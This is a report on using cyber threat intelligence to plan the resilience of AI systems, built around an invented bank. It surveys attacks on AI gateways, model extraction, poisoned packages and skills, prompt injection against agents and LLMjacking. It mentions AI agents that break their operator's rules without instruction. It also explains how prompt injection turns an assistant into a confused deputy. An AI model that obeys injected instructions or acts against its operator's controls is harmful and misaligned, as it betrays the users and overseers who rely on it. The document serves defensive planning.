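# Using cyber threat intelligence in resilience planning for AI systems

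## What threat intelligence is and where it enters the resilience cycle

Cyber threat intelligence is information about attackers, their aims and their methods that analysts collect and assess to inform decisions. Security teams defending ordinary computer networks have long used it to help decide which weaknesses to repair first, which alarms to take seriously and which attacks to rehearse. Organisations that build or run AI systems face the same choices about newer assets, with fewer recorded attacks to learn from.

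*Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates threat information from threat intelligence. Threat information is anything related to a threat that might help an organisation protect itself or notice an attacker. It becomes intelligence once someone has analysed, interpreted or enriched it enough to provide the context for a decision. The link to a decision is the most important part of this definition. A feed of ten thousand suspicious network addresses is only information, whereas a page explaining that a criminal group attacks banks' chatbots, how it does so and what stopped it last time is intelligence if someone at the bank can act on it.

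The UK government's *Cyber Threat Intelligence in Government* (2019), a guide for departments, uses that proviso to test whether a department is ready for threat intelligence. A warning doesn't help a monitoring team that is too slow to use it or a system owner who has no power to act on it. The guide advises departments to spend no more than 5% of their security budget on intelligence until the basic defences are in place or realistically on the way. It also describes five phases of producing intelligence, taken from military practice: direction, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. Direction matters most because it drives the other four. It mainly produces intelligence requirements, each a written question that intelligence must answer because a named decision depends on it.

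An invented bank, used here as an example, has a customer-service assistant that answers questions by reading the bank's own documents, files that customers upload and public web pages. The assistant can look up a customer's account and open a case for staff, but it cannot move money. The bank's 400 developers use coding agents, programs in which a model reads the code base, edits files and runs commands. The assistant and the coding agents send their requests through an AI gateway, software that passes requests from applications to model providers. The gateway stores the access keys for the three providers the bank buys models from. One of the bank's intelligence requirements might be "Are criminals hiding instructions in web pages to manipulate customer-service assistants?" The head of digital services needs the answer to decide whether the assistant should keep reading public web pages.

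### Actors, methods and traces

A threat actor is a person, group, state or autonomous AI agent that carries out attacks. Johnson and colleagues (2016) considered only individuals and groups. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a type of incident in which an AI agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules or controls without being told to by the operator or an adversary. (US agency documents of autumn 2026 use "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones used "AI"; NSA and CISA are the US agencies for signals intelligence and for civilian cybersecurity.) An organisation that such an agent breaks into has much the same damage to contain as after a human intrusion, but its analysts have a harder job because the usual questions about who profits may have no answer.

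Analysts describe an actor's behaviour as tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). These are the attacker's goal at each stage, the method used to reach it, and the specific way the attacker carries it out. If an attacker wants the bank's assistant to reveal account details, the tactic is obtaining the data. The technique is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material a model reads so that it acts for the attacker. The procedure might be to put near-invisible text at the foot of an uploaded proof of address. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists standard names for such techniques.

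An indicator of compromise is a trace that suggests an attack has happened. Classic examples are a network address, a web domain or a file hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) lists AI counterparts, including hashes of malicious model files that security researchers found on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It also suggests suspicious model weights, unusual patterns in a dataset and altered training scripts.

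These indicators are easy to evade. Changing a single byte of a model file changes its hash, so an attacker can get past a block list by making a trivial edit and saving the file again. Krawczyk and colleagues propose "fuzzy" and "deep" hashing, which give similar files similar fingerprints, but they leave the design and testing of AI-specific indicators to future work. Indicators probably work even less well against prompt injection, since an attacker can reword the same instruction endlessly. A defender of AI systems therefore gains more from knowing an attacker's methods than from collecting indicators.

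### Three levels of intelligence

The UK government guide divides intelligence into three levels according to who uses it.

Strategic intelligence goes to senior managers, usually as prose, and informs business decisions. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents through the material the agents read. This trade-press report is weak evidence for a technical change, but it is enough for the bank's board to consider whether an assistant that reads the open web is worth the added risk.

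Operational intelligence concerns actors and their likely methods. Security managers use it to decide where to spend effort, and incident responders use it to work out what they are facing. For example, *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes an attack on an AI assistant that sorts security alerts. Without stealing a password or breaking into a server, the attacker plants instructions in content that the assistant will later retrieve. If the assistant treats that content as an order instead of as evidence, it may downgrade a serious incident and never pass it to a human analyst. The scenario is an illustration, not a case report, but with a real report this detailed, the bank's security manager would know to separate outside text from instructions before buying another firewall.

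Tactical intelligence is the most technical level. Monitoring teams and network administrators use it to separate real alarms from false ones and to update blocking rules. With the hash of a malicious model file, for example, the bank can stop its developers' machines from downloading that file the same afternoon.

The boundaries are loose, according to the guide, and some practitioners add a fourth, "technical" level. One good report can serve all three, with a paragraph for the board, a method for the security manager and a list of traces for the monitoring team. The financial sector also uses this division. The ECB's *CIISI-EU Community Rulebook* commits central banks, European financial infrastructures and their critical suppliers to sharing strategic, operational and tactical information with one another.

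### What an AI system adds to the target

AI systems run on servers, accounts and databases, which attackers can target as they would in any other system. Krawczyk and colleagues add four more targets: training data, model weights, model architectures and the interfaces applications use to reach a model. An organisation that rents its models also has assets around the model to protect.

| Asset | What it is | What an attacker may do |
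|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples from which a model learns | Steal it, or corrupt it so that the finished model misbehaves |
| Model weights | The numbers that training produces and that make up the model | Copy the model, or insert a backdoor that a chosen trigger activates |
| Prompts | The operator's standing instructions and the users' messages | Extract the instructions or override them |
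| Retrieval stores | Documents that the system searches for text to give the model | Plant text that steers the answers |
| AI gateway | The software between applications and model providers | Read or alter the traffic of every application, and collect the stored keys |
| Agent tools | The functions through which a model acts, such as an account lookup | Make the model use its legitimate powers for the attacker |
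| Provider keys | Secrets that give access to a provider's models | Use the models at the owner's expense |

Guarding a model's weights does not fully protect it, because an attacker can copy its abilities using only its ordinary interface. In this attack, called model extraction, the attacker queries the model many times and trains another model on the answers.

The agent tools are the least familiar item. A language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's message, retrieved documents and the output of its tools as one stretch of text, and prompt injection exploits this. Allahbakhsh and colleagues compare the result to the "confused deputy", an old computer security problem in which an attacker tricks a privileged program into misusing its authority. The bank's assistant is authorized to look up accounts, so an attacker only has to influence which account it looks up and what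 it does with the answer.

The UK government guide recommends valuing each asset both by what its loss would cost the organisation and by what it is worth to an attacker. For example, the bank can cancel and replace a provider key cheaply, so an inventory based only on replacement cost would rank it near the bottom, but a thief can use the key to run an expensive model until someone notices. Because the bank rents its models, training data and weights are mostly its providers' responsibility, and the bank's own exposure is in the lower rows of the table.

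The terminology for the attacks themselves is still changing. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the life cycle stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. NIST published this draft on 9 November 2026 as the successor to its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) and is taking comments until 18 December. In its announcement, NIST (2026) describes the new edition as focused on agentic systems, and the draft indexes attacks on them separately. An organisation that labels its records with the draft's categories will probably have to relabel some of them when the final version appears.

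An attack on AI is one that targets an AI system, whether or not the attacker uses AI. A cloned voice that talks a bank clerk into a transfer is an attack that uses AI, but it doesn't involve the bank's AI systems. Text hidden on a web page to manipulate an AI system is an attack on AI, even if the attacker wrote it without AI. An attacker's AI agent that probes the gateway for flaws both uses AI and targets it. For a planner protecting AI systems, an attacker's use of AI matters where it makes attacks on those systems cheaper, faster or available to more people.

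Official documents divide the subject in different ways. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, treats the security of AI systems separately from the use of AI for defence. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers both attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Anyone who counts "AI incidents" across such sources needs to check which of these categories each figure includes.

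### The resilience cycle

Resilience is the ability to anticipate attacks, withstand them, recover from them and adapt afterwards. Unlike prevention, planning for resilience means assuming that some attacks will succeed. An organisation assesses its risks, prepares, tests, responds, recovers and revises its plan, then begins the cycle again. Suppose a bank's analysts have just read about new criminal tools for prompt injection.

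During risk assessment, threat intelligence analysts supply what they know about who attacks assistants of this kind, with what skill and for what gain. The bank then decides how the risk ranks against its others and who owns it. During preparation, the bank uses what is known about the attackers' methods to choose defences. For instance, it might bar the assistant from looking up accounts in any conversation in which it has read an outside page. The same methods then form the basis of a test scenario. In the most demanding kind of test, a threat-led penetration test, testers attack live systems using scenarios built from intelligence about likely attackers. The bank uses the results to decide whether the defence is good enough or the service has to change.

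During an attack, responders need indicators to find the affected conversations and some idea of what this attacker tends to do next. They decide what to switch off, which could be web reading alone, the whole assistant or every key in the gateway. During recovery, they need to know how such attackers stay in a system, since text planted in the retrieval store would survive a restart. They must also decide when to turn the service back on, and NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work. In the final stage, revision, managers use the bank's own incident to change the plan and to set the analysts' next questions. The incident is now some of the best intelligence the bank has, because attackers who have succeeded once are likely to return.

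Published frameworks divide this work differently. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) uses the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The three agencies use five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Neither list has a separate stage for testing, so an organisation that bases its plan on either one should add testing explicitly.

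The cycle has to repeat because attackers change their methods to get round defences, and a penetration test describes a system only on the day it is run. A mathematical proof that NIST (2026) announced in June 2026 offers theoretical support for a security model in which defenders continuously monitor and update AI systems. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI.

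### From cyber red-teaming to AI red-teaming

Testing is perhaps the stage with the least settled methods for AI. A red team imitates an attacker, with permission, to find out whether defences hold. *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the practice as relatively mature in cybersecurity and "fuzzier" in AI. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 69 papers about cyber red-teaming and 99 about AI red-teaming. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported the groundwork of a cyber engagement, such as agreeing the scope, scanning the system and analysing its weaknesses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) likewise criticises AI testers for looking for flaws in the model and overlooking the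 system around it.

The two practices differ in what counts as a successful attack. A conventional tester shows unauthorised access or control. Allahbakhsh and colleagues would also count induced behaviour if the attacker has a feasible path, the threat model is defined, testers can observe the behaviour, and it damages something the system exists to do. These conditions keep ordinary model errors out of the findings. Because a model may respond differently to the same input, the evidence is often a success rate rather than a single demonstration.

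AI models are also harder to repair than conventional software. Programmers can often fix a software vulnerability with a small code change, but many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an image classifier, for over a decade with little progress on robustness. Conventional computing has a few flaws that are similarly hard to fix, such as the Spectre weakness in modern processors. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating AI the same way, with layers of defence around a component that nobody can fully secure.

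They want the two practices to merge. Their opponents reply that AI differs in kind from other software, needs its own channels for disclosing flaws, and would be harmed by having the wrong structure imported from cybersecurity while it is changing rapidly. For an organisation planning against attackers, merging seems better. A thief who wants the bank's provider keys will use whichever route is easier, hidden text that misleads a coding agent or an unpatched gateway server, and a team that tests only one will miss the other. The opponents have a stronger case on harms that involve no attacker, such as a chatbot distressing a vulnerable user, because knowledge of threat actors does little to help testers find them.

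## What attackers have been doing to AI systems

In 2026, investigators found attackers mainly in the software around AI models. They took access keys, computing power and data, usually by methods much older than language models. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a series that draws on Google's own platforms and on incident response by its subsidiary Mandiant, reported no breakthrough in bypassing the core security of the leading models. Attackers were instead targeting the libraries, connectors and add-ons that make a model useful. An organisation that rents its models, like the invented bank, is responsible for many of those parts itself.

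Each investigator sees only some of this activity. Microsoft works from telemetry, the activity records that security software collects on the machines it protects. Victims call in Mandiant after a break-in. The cloud security company Wiz sets up decoys and records who attacks them. Their cases show what attackers do but are a poor basis for estimating how often attackers do it.

### Gateways and orchestration software

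In August 2026 Microsoft described attacks on three AI systems: a LiteLLM gateway, a RAGFlow retrieval system and a Kestra workflow system. It reconstructed each attack from telemetry.

The LiteLLM case is closest to the bank's situation. LiteLLM is an AI gateway, so it may hold provider keys, the password to its own database and the "virtual keys" it issues to applications in place of the real ones. Microsoft assesses with high confidence that the attackers likely got in by exploiting the gateway's exposed interface. It considers the evidence consistent with a combination of two flaws listed in the public CVE catalogue, CVE-2026-42271 and CVE-2026-48710. The first lets a logged-in user run commands on the server through a feature for testing connections to tools. The second, in a web framework called Starlette, can let an outsider skip the login. The attack then went through six stages.

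1. The attackers read the settings held in the gateway's running process and picked out provider keys, the gateway's master key, passwords and the database address. Their program tried three ways of sending these out, in case the network blocked one.
2. They downloaded further programs disguised as ordinary Linux services, by two separate routes.
3. They checked what privileges they had, which network ports were open and whether other intruders were already using the machine.
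4. They prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency and deleted the scheduled tasks of rival miners.
5. They used the stolen database address and password to log in to the gateway's database, and copied its records of models and virtual keys.
6. They added their own login key to a service account, hid programs that would restart themselves and locked some files against changes.

By the end of the attack, the attackers had a way to get back in and possibly the credentials of every application behind the gateway. A break-in at an ordinary web application would usually have exposed much less.

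RAGFlow processes documents and finds passages in them for a model to use. The first sign of the attack was a request from the RAGFlow server to an outside address supplied by the attacker, a common way to probe for weaknesses. Several days later, the attacker's code ran inside the same service. Microsoft has high confidence that the attacker likely got in through the exposed application, but only low confidence about which flaw, if any, let the code run. Several published flaws would fit, and because all the relevant code runs inside one process, Microsoft could not use the telemetry to distinguish them.

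This attacker was more patient. The code first located the RAGFlow installation and the part that handles provider settings. It then created a hidden add-on, changed the startup files so that the add-on would load with the service, refreshed the add-on and left a marker to show that installation was complete. Whenever someone entered or changed the settings for a model provider, the add-on copied the provider's name, the model, the key and the connection address and sent them out. An administrator who noticed a stolen key and entered a new one on the same page would therefore have exposed the replacement too. The add-on also suppressed its own errors so that the settings page kept working. Microsoft found no mining.

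Kestra runs automated workflows, so anyone who can create a workflow can run code. In its text, Microsoft says with high confidence that the attackers likely exploited CVE-2026-49869, a flaw that lets an outsider bypass the login. Its summary table lists the flaw only as relevant context for an attack on the exposed interface. The flaw is therefore a good candidate for the cause, but planners should not record it as confirmed.

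The attackers started two command sessions from a workflow in quick succession, but did little in the first. In the second, they reached the control channel of Docker, which runs programs in isolated packages called containers. They used it to read the settings of neighbouring containers, which often include cloud keys and database passwords, and then installed a cryptocurrency miner under a false name. A later workflow collected more data and stored the results in Kestra's database, which left fewer files for an investigator to find.

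Several of the attackers' programs had tidy structure, explanatory comments and careful error handling, which are often signs of AI-generated code. Microsoft draws no conclusion about who or what wrote the programs.

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* supports the account of LiteLLM with a different kind of evidence. It reports on honeypots, which are decoy systems that a defender exposes to study attackers. The honeypots ran LiteLLM, Langflow, Flowise, Ollama and other AI software, and Wiz found three patterns: attacks on the connections between agents and tools, prompt injection against agents, and methods of theft adapted to AI software.

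The attacks on tool connections involved the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI agents to call outside tools. Attackers exploited two flaws in LiteLLM's support for it. Wiz had discovered the first earlier in the year. When a login token failed its check, the gateway treated the sender as a user with no restrictions instead of refusing the request. Attackers used this flaw to list the available models. The second was the command-running flaw that Microsoft suspects. Attackers registered a fake tool server whose startup command installed a miner, then returned a valid reply so that the connection test appeared to succeed. The miner kept running in memory after its installation files were gone.

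In June 2026, CISA added that flaw to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack. According to Wiz, outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combine this flaw with the Starlette flaw. This evidence makes Microsoft's explanation of how the attackers entered the gateway it investigated more believable, but doesn't prove it.

The methods of theft show that some attackers, or whoever wrote their tools, know this software well. Attackers read LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory because it was not in a file on the decoy's disk. On decoys that still had the default master key, they asked the model to identify itself. The answer lets an attacker decide whether to steal the key, use up the victim's allowance or move on. On a Langflow decoy, one attacker hid a miner in a folder with the same name as the settings folder of the coding agent Claude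 Code, which an administrator could easily mistake for a normal part of the machine.

Wiz gives no attack counts, and its honeypots were deliberately reachable from the internet, so the bank can draw only a narrower conclusion from the findings. If outsiders can reach the management pages of the bank's gateway, the bank should expect attackers who already know where the keys are.

### Models and AI research

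An attacker needs only a customer account to extract a model. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a rise in extraction attempts by private companies and researchers around the world. During 2025, it saw no direct attacks on frontier models, the most capable ones, by the state and propaganda groups it tracks.

One campaign against Google's Gemini models used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which it normally only summarises for users. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that the attackers wanted to reproduce this reasoning in languages other than English. It says its systems recognised the attack as it happened and protected the full reasoning. The evidence that the prompts arrived is strong because Google can see its own traffic, but the purpose is an inference, and it is harder for Google to establish how much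 the attackers' own models gained. Google also has a commercial interest in calling this theft. Training one model on another's answers is a standard technique called distillation, which Google sells as a service to its customers but forbids without permission.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI's September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), has since accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the six companies have extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They judge that the Chinese government likely knew about the campaigns.

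The advisory describes an organised operation in which the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They sent requests through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from and got round the American companies' regional bans. If a provider blocked one route, the software switched to another. The companies also checked the quality of the answers, since a provider that suspects extraction may make its answers less useful for training.

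Some of the agencies' dates conflict. They say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models using models that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but those two came out after July 2025, and R1 came out early that year. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models. The general accusation fits what Google saw in its own traffic, but I have less trust in the list of which company copied which model.

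Model extraction is mostly not a risk to the bank. Google considers it a risk to developers and providers of models, not to ordinary users. Google gives the example of a model tuned for financial analysis, which a competitor might want to copy. If the bank offers such a model to clients, it will face this risk.

Other attackers break in and steal AI work. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) summarises the September edition of Google's series. In the second quarter of 2026, extortion gangs stole models, prompts, source code and research from technology, healthcare, pharmaceutical and media companies, and threatened to publish them unless the victims paid. Google also describes a Chinese state group, UNC6508, that targets AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America. (Google gives "UNC" numbers to clusters of activity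 it has not yet tied to an established group.) SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* describes this espionage as a multi-year campaign.

These cases are compatible with Google's finding in February, which concerned direct attacks on frontier models. State spies can seek AI research without attacking the models that large companies sell. The extortion cases matter more to the bank. Although the bank owns no model, a gang could hold its source code and its assistant's standing instructions to ransom.

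### Packages, skills and coding tools

In a supply-chain attack, victims install the attacker's code as part of software they trust. In late March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP, which Google tracks as UNC6780, claimed responsibility for tampering with LiteLLM, the vulnerability scanner Trivy and other popular projects on GitHub, a platform where developers store and share code. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the group got in through compromised packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and through malicious "pull requests", which are proposed changes to a project's code. It then planted a program that stole cloud keys and GitHub access tokens from the machines victims used to build software. TeamPCP made money from these credentials through partnerships with ransomware and extortion gangs.

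Mandiant worked on numerous incidents connected with this campaign, so it certainly reached real victims. It is less clear how many AI keys were stolen. Google says exposure could be considerable because LiteLLM is popular, which is a reasonable inference but not a count of thefts.

A bank that never exposes its gateway to the internet can still suffer this kind of attack. Its own staff would install the tampered version during an update, putting it where the keys are stored.

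By September the group was attacking coding tools more directly. According to Coker, its credential stealer, Dustmaker, takes access tokens from the memory of GitHub's automated build machines, which lets the group publish tampered packages that pass automated trust checks. Dustmaker also adds or alters files in the hidden project folders that AI coding assistants use, where the changes are hard to distinguish from normal development files. TeamPCP also collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

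Google expects others to imitate TeamPCP, partly because some of the group's malware is now public. SecurityWeek names two of these programs, Shai-Hulud and Miasma, and reports that the group has used more than half a dozen methods against AI tools and open-source development since March. Besides PyPI, TeamPCP has attacked npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, and Docker Hub, a public library of containers.

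Google also thinks developers who work faster with AI assistants have likely been checking outside packages less carefully. This is plausible, but nobody in these accounts measured it. The bank's 400 developers are exposed whether or not this is true, because their coding agents read project files and run commands. An altered settings file could influence an agent that already has permission to do what the attacker wants.

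Attackers have also distributed malicious add-ons for AI agents. OpenClaw is an AI agent with extensive access to its user's computer, and users can add packages called skills to extend it. In February 2026, researchers at VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, reported on the security risks of these skills. Google observed malicious packages that posed as skills and contained hidden routines to run code on the user's machine. The evidence does not show how many users installed one. OpenClaw's public marketplace now scans every skill before release, and blocks it or adds a warning if the scan finds a problem.

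The same caution applies to model files. Files in some formats can run code when a program loads the model, and the indicators that Krawczyk and colleagues listed include malicious files found on Hugging Face. A malicious file on a public platform is proof that someone tried the method, but an analyst would need evidence that a victim loaded it to count it as a successful attack.

### Prompt injection against agents

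Field evidence on prompt injection is weaker than on stolen keys. Some comes from Wiz's honeypots, where attackers sent prompts to decoys running LangChain, Flowise, OpenWebUI and Node-RED, apparently to make an agent run a command on the computer it runs on.

Wiz calls the method "blind" prompt injection because the attacker does not need to see the agent's reply. The injected command makes the computer look up an internet address that the attacker controls. If the lookup arrives, the attacker knows the agent ran the command, and a code in the address identifies the target. The attacker then makes the machine download the real program from a text-sharing website, which keeps the program out of the application's logs and makes it easy to change. The attackers encoded their commands to get past simple filters. Successful sessions ended with a cryptocurrency miner on the machine.

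Wiz did not capture the wording of the prompts, so it reconstructed a likely version from the processes that ran on the decoys and from public guides to prompt injection. The commands are well documented, but the claim that a prompt caused a model to run them is partly an inference.

The findings also leave the bank's question about instructions hidden in web pages largely unanswered. The attackers in Wiz's account sent their instructions directly to exposed agents, not through web pages. Underhill's August report suggests that criminals are building tools for the indirect route, but this is evidence of interest more than of success.

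What the agent can do also matters. The attack that Wiz recorded would fail against the bank's assistant, which cannot run commands. The coding agents are the closer match because they can, even though an attacker would need to reach them through a file or web page instead of an open connection.

Some attempted prompt injections are not part of a break-in. For example, NSA, CISA and FBI say MiniMax used prompt injections to try to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

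### Stolen accounts and computing power

Criminals want AI accounts because they struggle to build their own models and depend on commercial ones, Google Threat Intelligence Group found. For example, an underground product called Xanthorox was advertised as a custom AI for hacking but ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. Criminals who want to use commercial models at scale need a supply of accounts that somebody else pays for.

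Security companies call the theft of access to large language models (LLMs) "LLMjacking". *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, 2026) describes cases from Mandiant's incident response work. The victims were in financial services, retail, technology and transport, across North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026).

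A typical attack starts with a stolen key, a hijacked login session or an access token left in public code. The intruder enters the victim's cloud account, gains more privileges, looks for further credentials and then gains access to the models. In several cases the attackers switched on model services that the victim had never used, so a company can fall victim to LLMjacking without having an AI system. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, adds that intruders may also exploit flaws in software that routes requests to models, as the bank's gateway does.

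Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals that reached $1 million at some organisations before they cut off access. One attacker made over 500,000 model requests in less than eight hours, or about 17 per second. Another kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts while watching the victim's billing page to track the charges.

Some criminals in this trade specialize in breaking in, while others run gateways, which Google calls "LLM Mixers", that pool stolen keys and sell access to them. One of these services offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left a single victim with almost $1 million in costs.

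Demand for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials seems to be rising. National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports from Google's September edition that their underground prices more than doubled in 2026. It also mentions an intruder who used a leaked GitHub token to set up AI services and powerful computers in a victim's cloud account, then looked for more graphics processors, the chips that run AI models.

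State groups want cheap, anonymous access too. In its May edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a China-linked group, UNC5673, that used publicly available software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Another, UNC6201, tried to use a script that registers premium accounts and cancels them immediately. Neither method requires a stolen key, so these cases are more useful to a model provider than to the bank.

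The evidence for theft of AI access is among the best in this field because it comes from real victims and their bills. But the published sums are extreme cases, so they are a poor guide to the cost of a typical theft. Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptocurrency mining in future. The intrusions that Microsoft and Wiz recorded suggest that many criminals still do both, since a compromised gateway gives them keys to steal as well as a processor they can use for mining.

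### How attackers are using agents

Google Threat Intelligence Group documented faster and more automated attacks in its 8 September 2026 edition. In one case from the second quarter, a criminal who had broken into an organisation's cloud account used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and launch a credential theft campaign in less than six hours.

In the campaign CyberInsider describes, the attacker wrote instructions for a set of agents in plain text files. The agents ran scans, fixed errors as they came up and changed network addresses without constant human direction. They captured thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations. Because they worked from inside the first victim's cloud account, their traffic came from legitimate addresses and was harder to recognise.

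The attacker's identity is uncertain. SecurityWeek attributes the campaign to TeamPCP, while Coker and CyberInsider mention only a financially motivated actor. An analyst at the bank should leave the name out unless the original report confirms it, because adding this case to TeamPCP's record would make the group look more capable.

Google also found a server where agents collected and checked stolen credentials. It held more than 23,800 secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. But as of September, Google had not seen attackers use a fully automated system against real targets to both find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws that have no fix yet.

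In the 16 November edition, subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", Google Threat Intelligence Group describes attackers moving from basic prompting to frameworks in which several agents work together. Kidwai (2026), in *Google Issues Ominous Warning*, names four of these frameworks: ARTEX, CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI. The user supplies a target and an objective. A planning agent then divides the work among other agents, which look for exposed files and known weaknesses, test login pages and try password resets. If a defence blocks them, they change address and try again.

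Attackers still get in mostly through exposed credentials and unpatched software, but they now need less work and skill. In September's main example, the attacker had to assemble a system of agents, whereas by November others could use a ready-made one. This probably means that more attackers will probe each exposed gateway and defenders will have less time to fix a flaw once it becomes public.

Kidwai also reports that attackers exploited more than 20 zero-days in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month a year earlier. This is weak evidence about AI because it compares a single month with an average and does not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not.

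In July 2026 AI agents acting without instruction also joined the list of attackers.

### The record by target

In the table below, "strong" means investigators saw the activity in real incidents or in their own traffic, often enough to rule out a one-off. "Moderate" means there were fewer cases or there is an important gap in the evidence, and "weak" means the main evidence comes from decoys or does not show a victim. MITRE ATLAS's technique maturity labels are narrower, since they record only whether a technique has worked in research, in a realistic demonstration or in a real attack.

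| Target | Actor type | Aim | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gateways | Unidentified intruders; a ransomware group, according to outside researchers | Provider keys, database records, mining | Strong: Microsoft investigated a real intrusion and Wiz recorded attacks on the same software |
| Retrieval and workflow software | Unidentified intruders | Newly entered keys, other secrets, mining | Moderate: one intrusion for each product, and the exact flaw is uncertain |
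| Abilities of frontier models | AI companies and researchers | Train a competing model cheaply | Strong that it happens; moderate on which company copied what |
| Private models, prompts and AI research | Extortion gangs and Chinese state spies | Ransom and espionage | Moderate: Google reports real cases, but the coverage gives few details |
| Software packages and coding tools | Criminals, chiefly TeamPCP | Credentials to sell or use in extortion | Strong on the attacks; the number of AI keys lost is unknown |
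| Agent skills and model files | Unidentified | Run code on the user's machine | Weak on harm: researchers found malicious files, but not how many people used them |
| Agents, through prompt injection | Unidentified | Run commands and install miners | Weak: decoys only, and Wiz did not capture the prompts |
| AI accounts and cloud computing power | Criminal thieves and resellers | Free use of models, and resale | Strong: Mandiant handled multiple incidents with large bills |

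## Collecting reports and judging how far to trust them

Companies, governments and volunteers publish more about attacks on AI than one bank's analysts can read, and much of it repeats the same few investigations. Analysts do better when they start with the decisions managers face, write down the questions managers need answered, and collect reports that help answer them. If they start by subscribing to every feed, they will spend most of their time on reports that don't affect any decision.

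### From assets to intelligence requirements

For each asset on its list, the bank can ask who would want it and why. Provider keys attract thieves who resell access to models. The code base and the 400 developers' machines attract groups like TeamPCP, which steal credentials through tampered packages. The assistant can look up accounts, so it would interest fraudsters who need personal details to impersonate a customer. State groups that spy on AI research probably have little interest in the AI systems of a bank that rents its models, although they may have other reasons to attack a bank.

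The next step is to find the decisions that knowledge of these actors could change. "Is our gateway up to date?" is not an intelligence requirement, because the bank's own staff can look it up. "What are the main threats to AI?" isn't one either, because no particular decision depends on the answer. Three that would work for the bank are:

| Question | Decision and owner | Finding that would change the decision |
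|---|---|---|
| Are criminals hiding instructions in web pages to manipulate customer-service assistants? | Whether the assistant keeps reading public web pages (head of digital services) | A well-supported case involving an assistant that reads outside pages and can look up customer data |
| How do attackers get into AI gateways, and how soon after a flaw becomes public? | Whether security updates to the gateway can wait for routine maintenance (head of infrastructure) | Attacks within days of disclosure on the software the bank runs |
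| Are attackers planting code or instructions in the packages and project files that coding agents use? | Whether agents may install outside packages without a developer's approval (head of software development) | A case in which a coding agent installed or ran the attacker's code |

The analysts should agree on the last column with the decision's owner before they start collecting. Otherwise managers and analysts can dismiss every case as irrelevant or treat any case as decisive, depending on whether they like the web-reading feature. Each requirement also needs a deadline, because the head of infrastructure will have to set an update schedule whether or not the answer has arrived.

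### How capable an attacker to expect

The bank also has to decide how capable an attacker to plan for. A widely used scale in AI security, from the US research organisation RAND, has five levels of "operational capacity" (OC). *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) introduced the scale, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses its definitions unchanged.

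| Level | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, and untargeted attacks by experienced hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professionals, and low-priority attacks by capable groups |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders |
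| OC4 | 100 people from varied professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The highest priorities of the most capable states |

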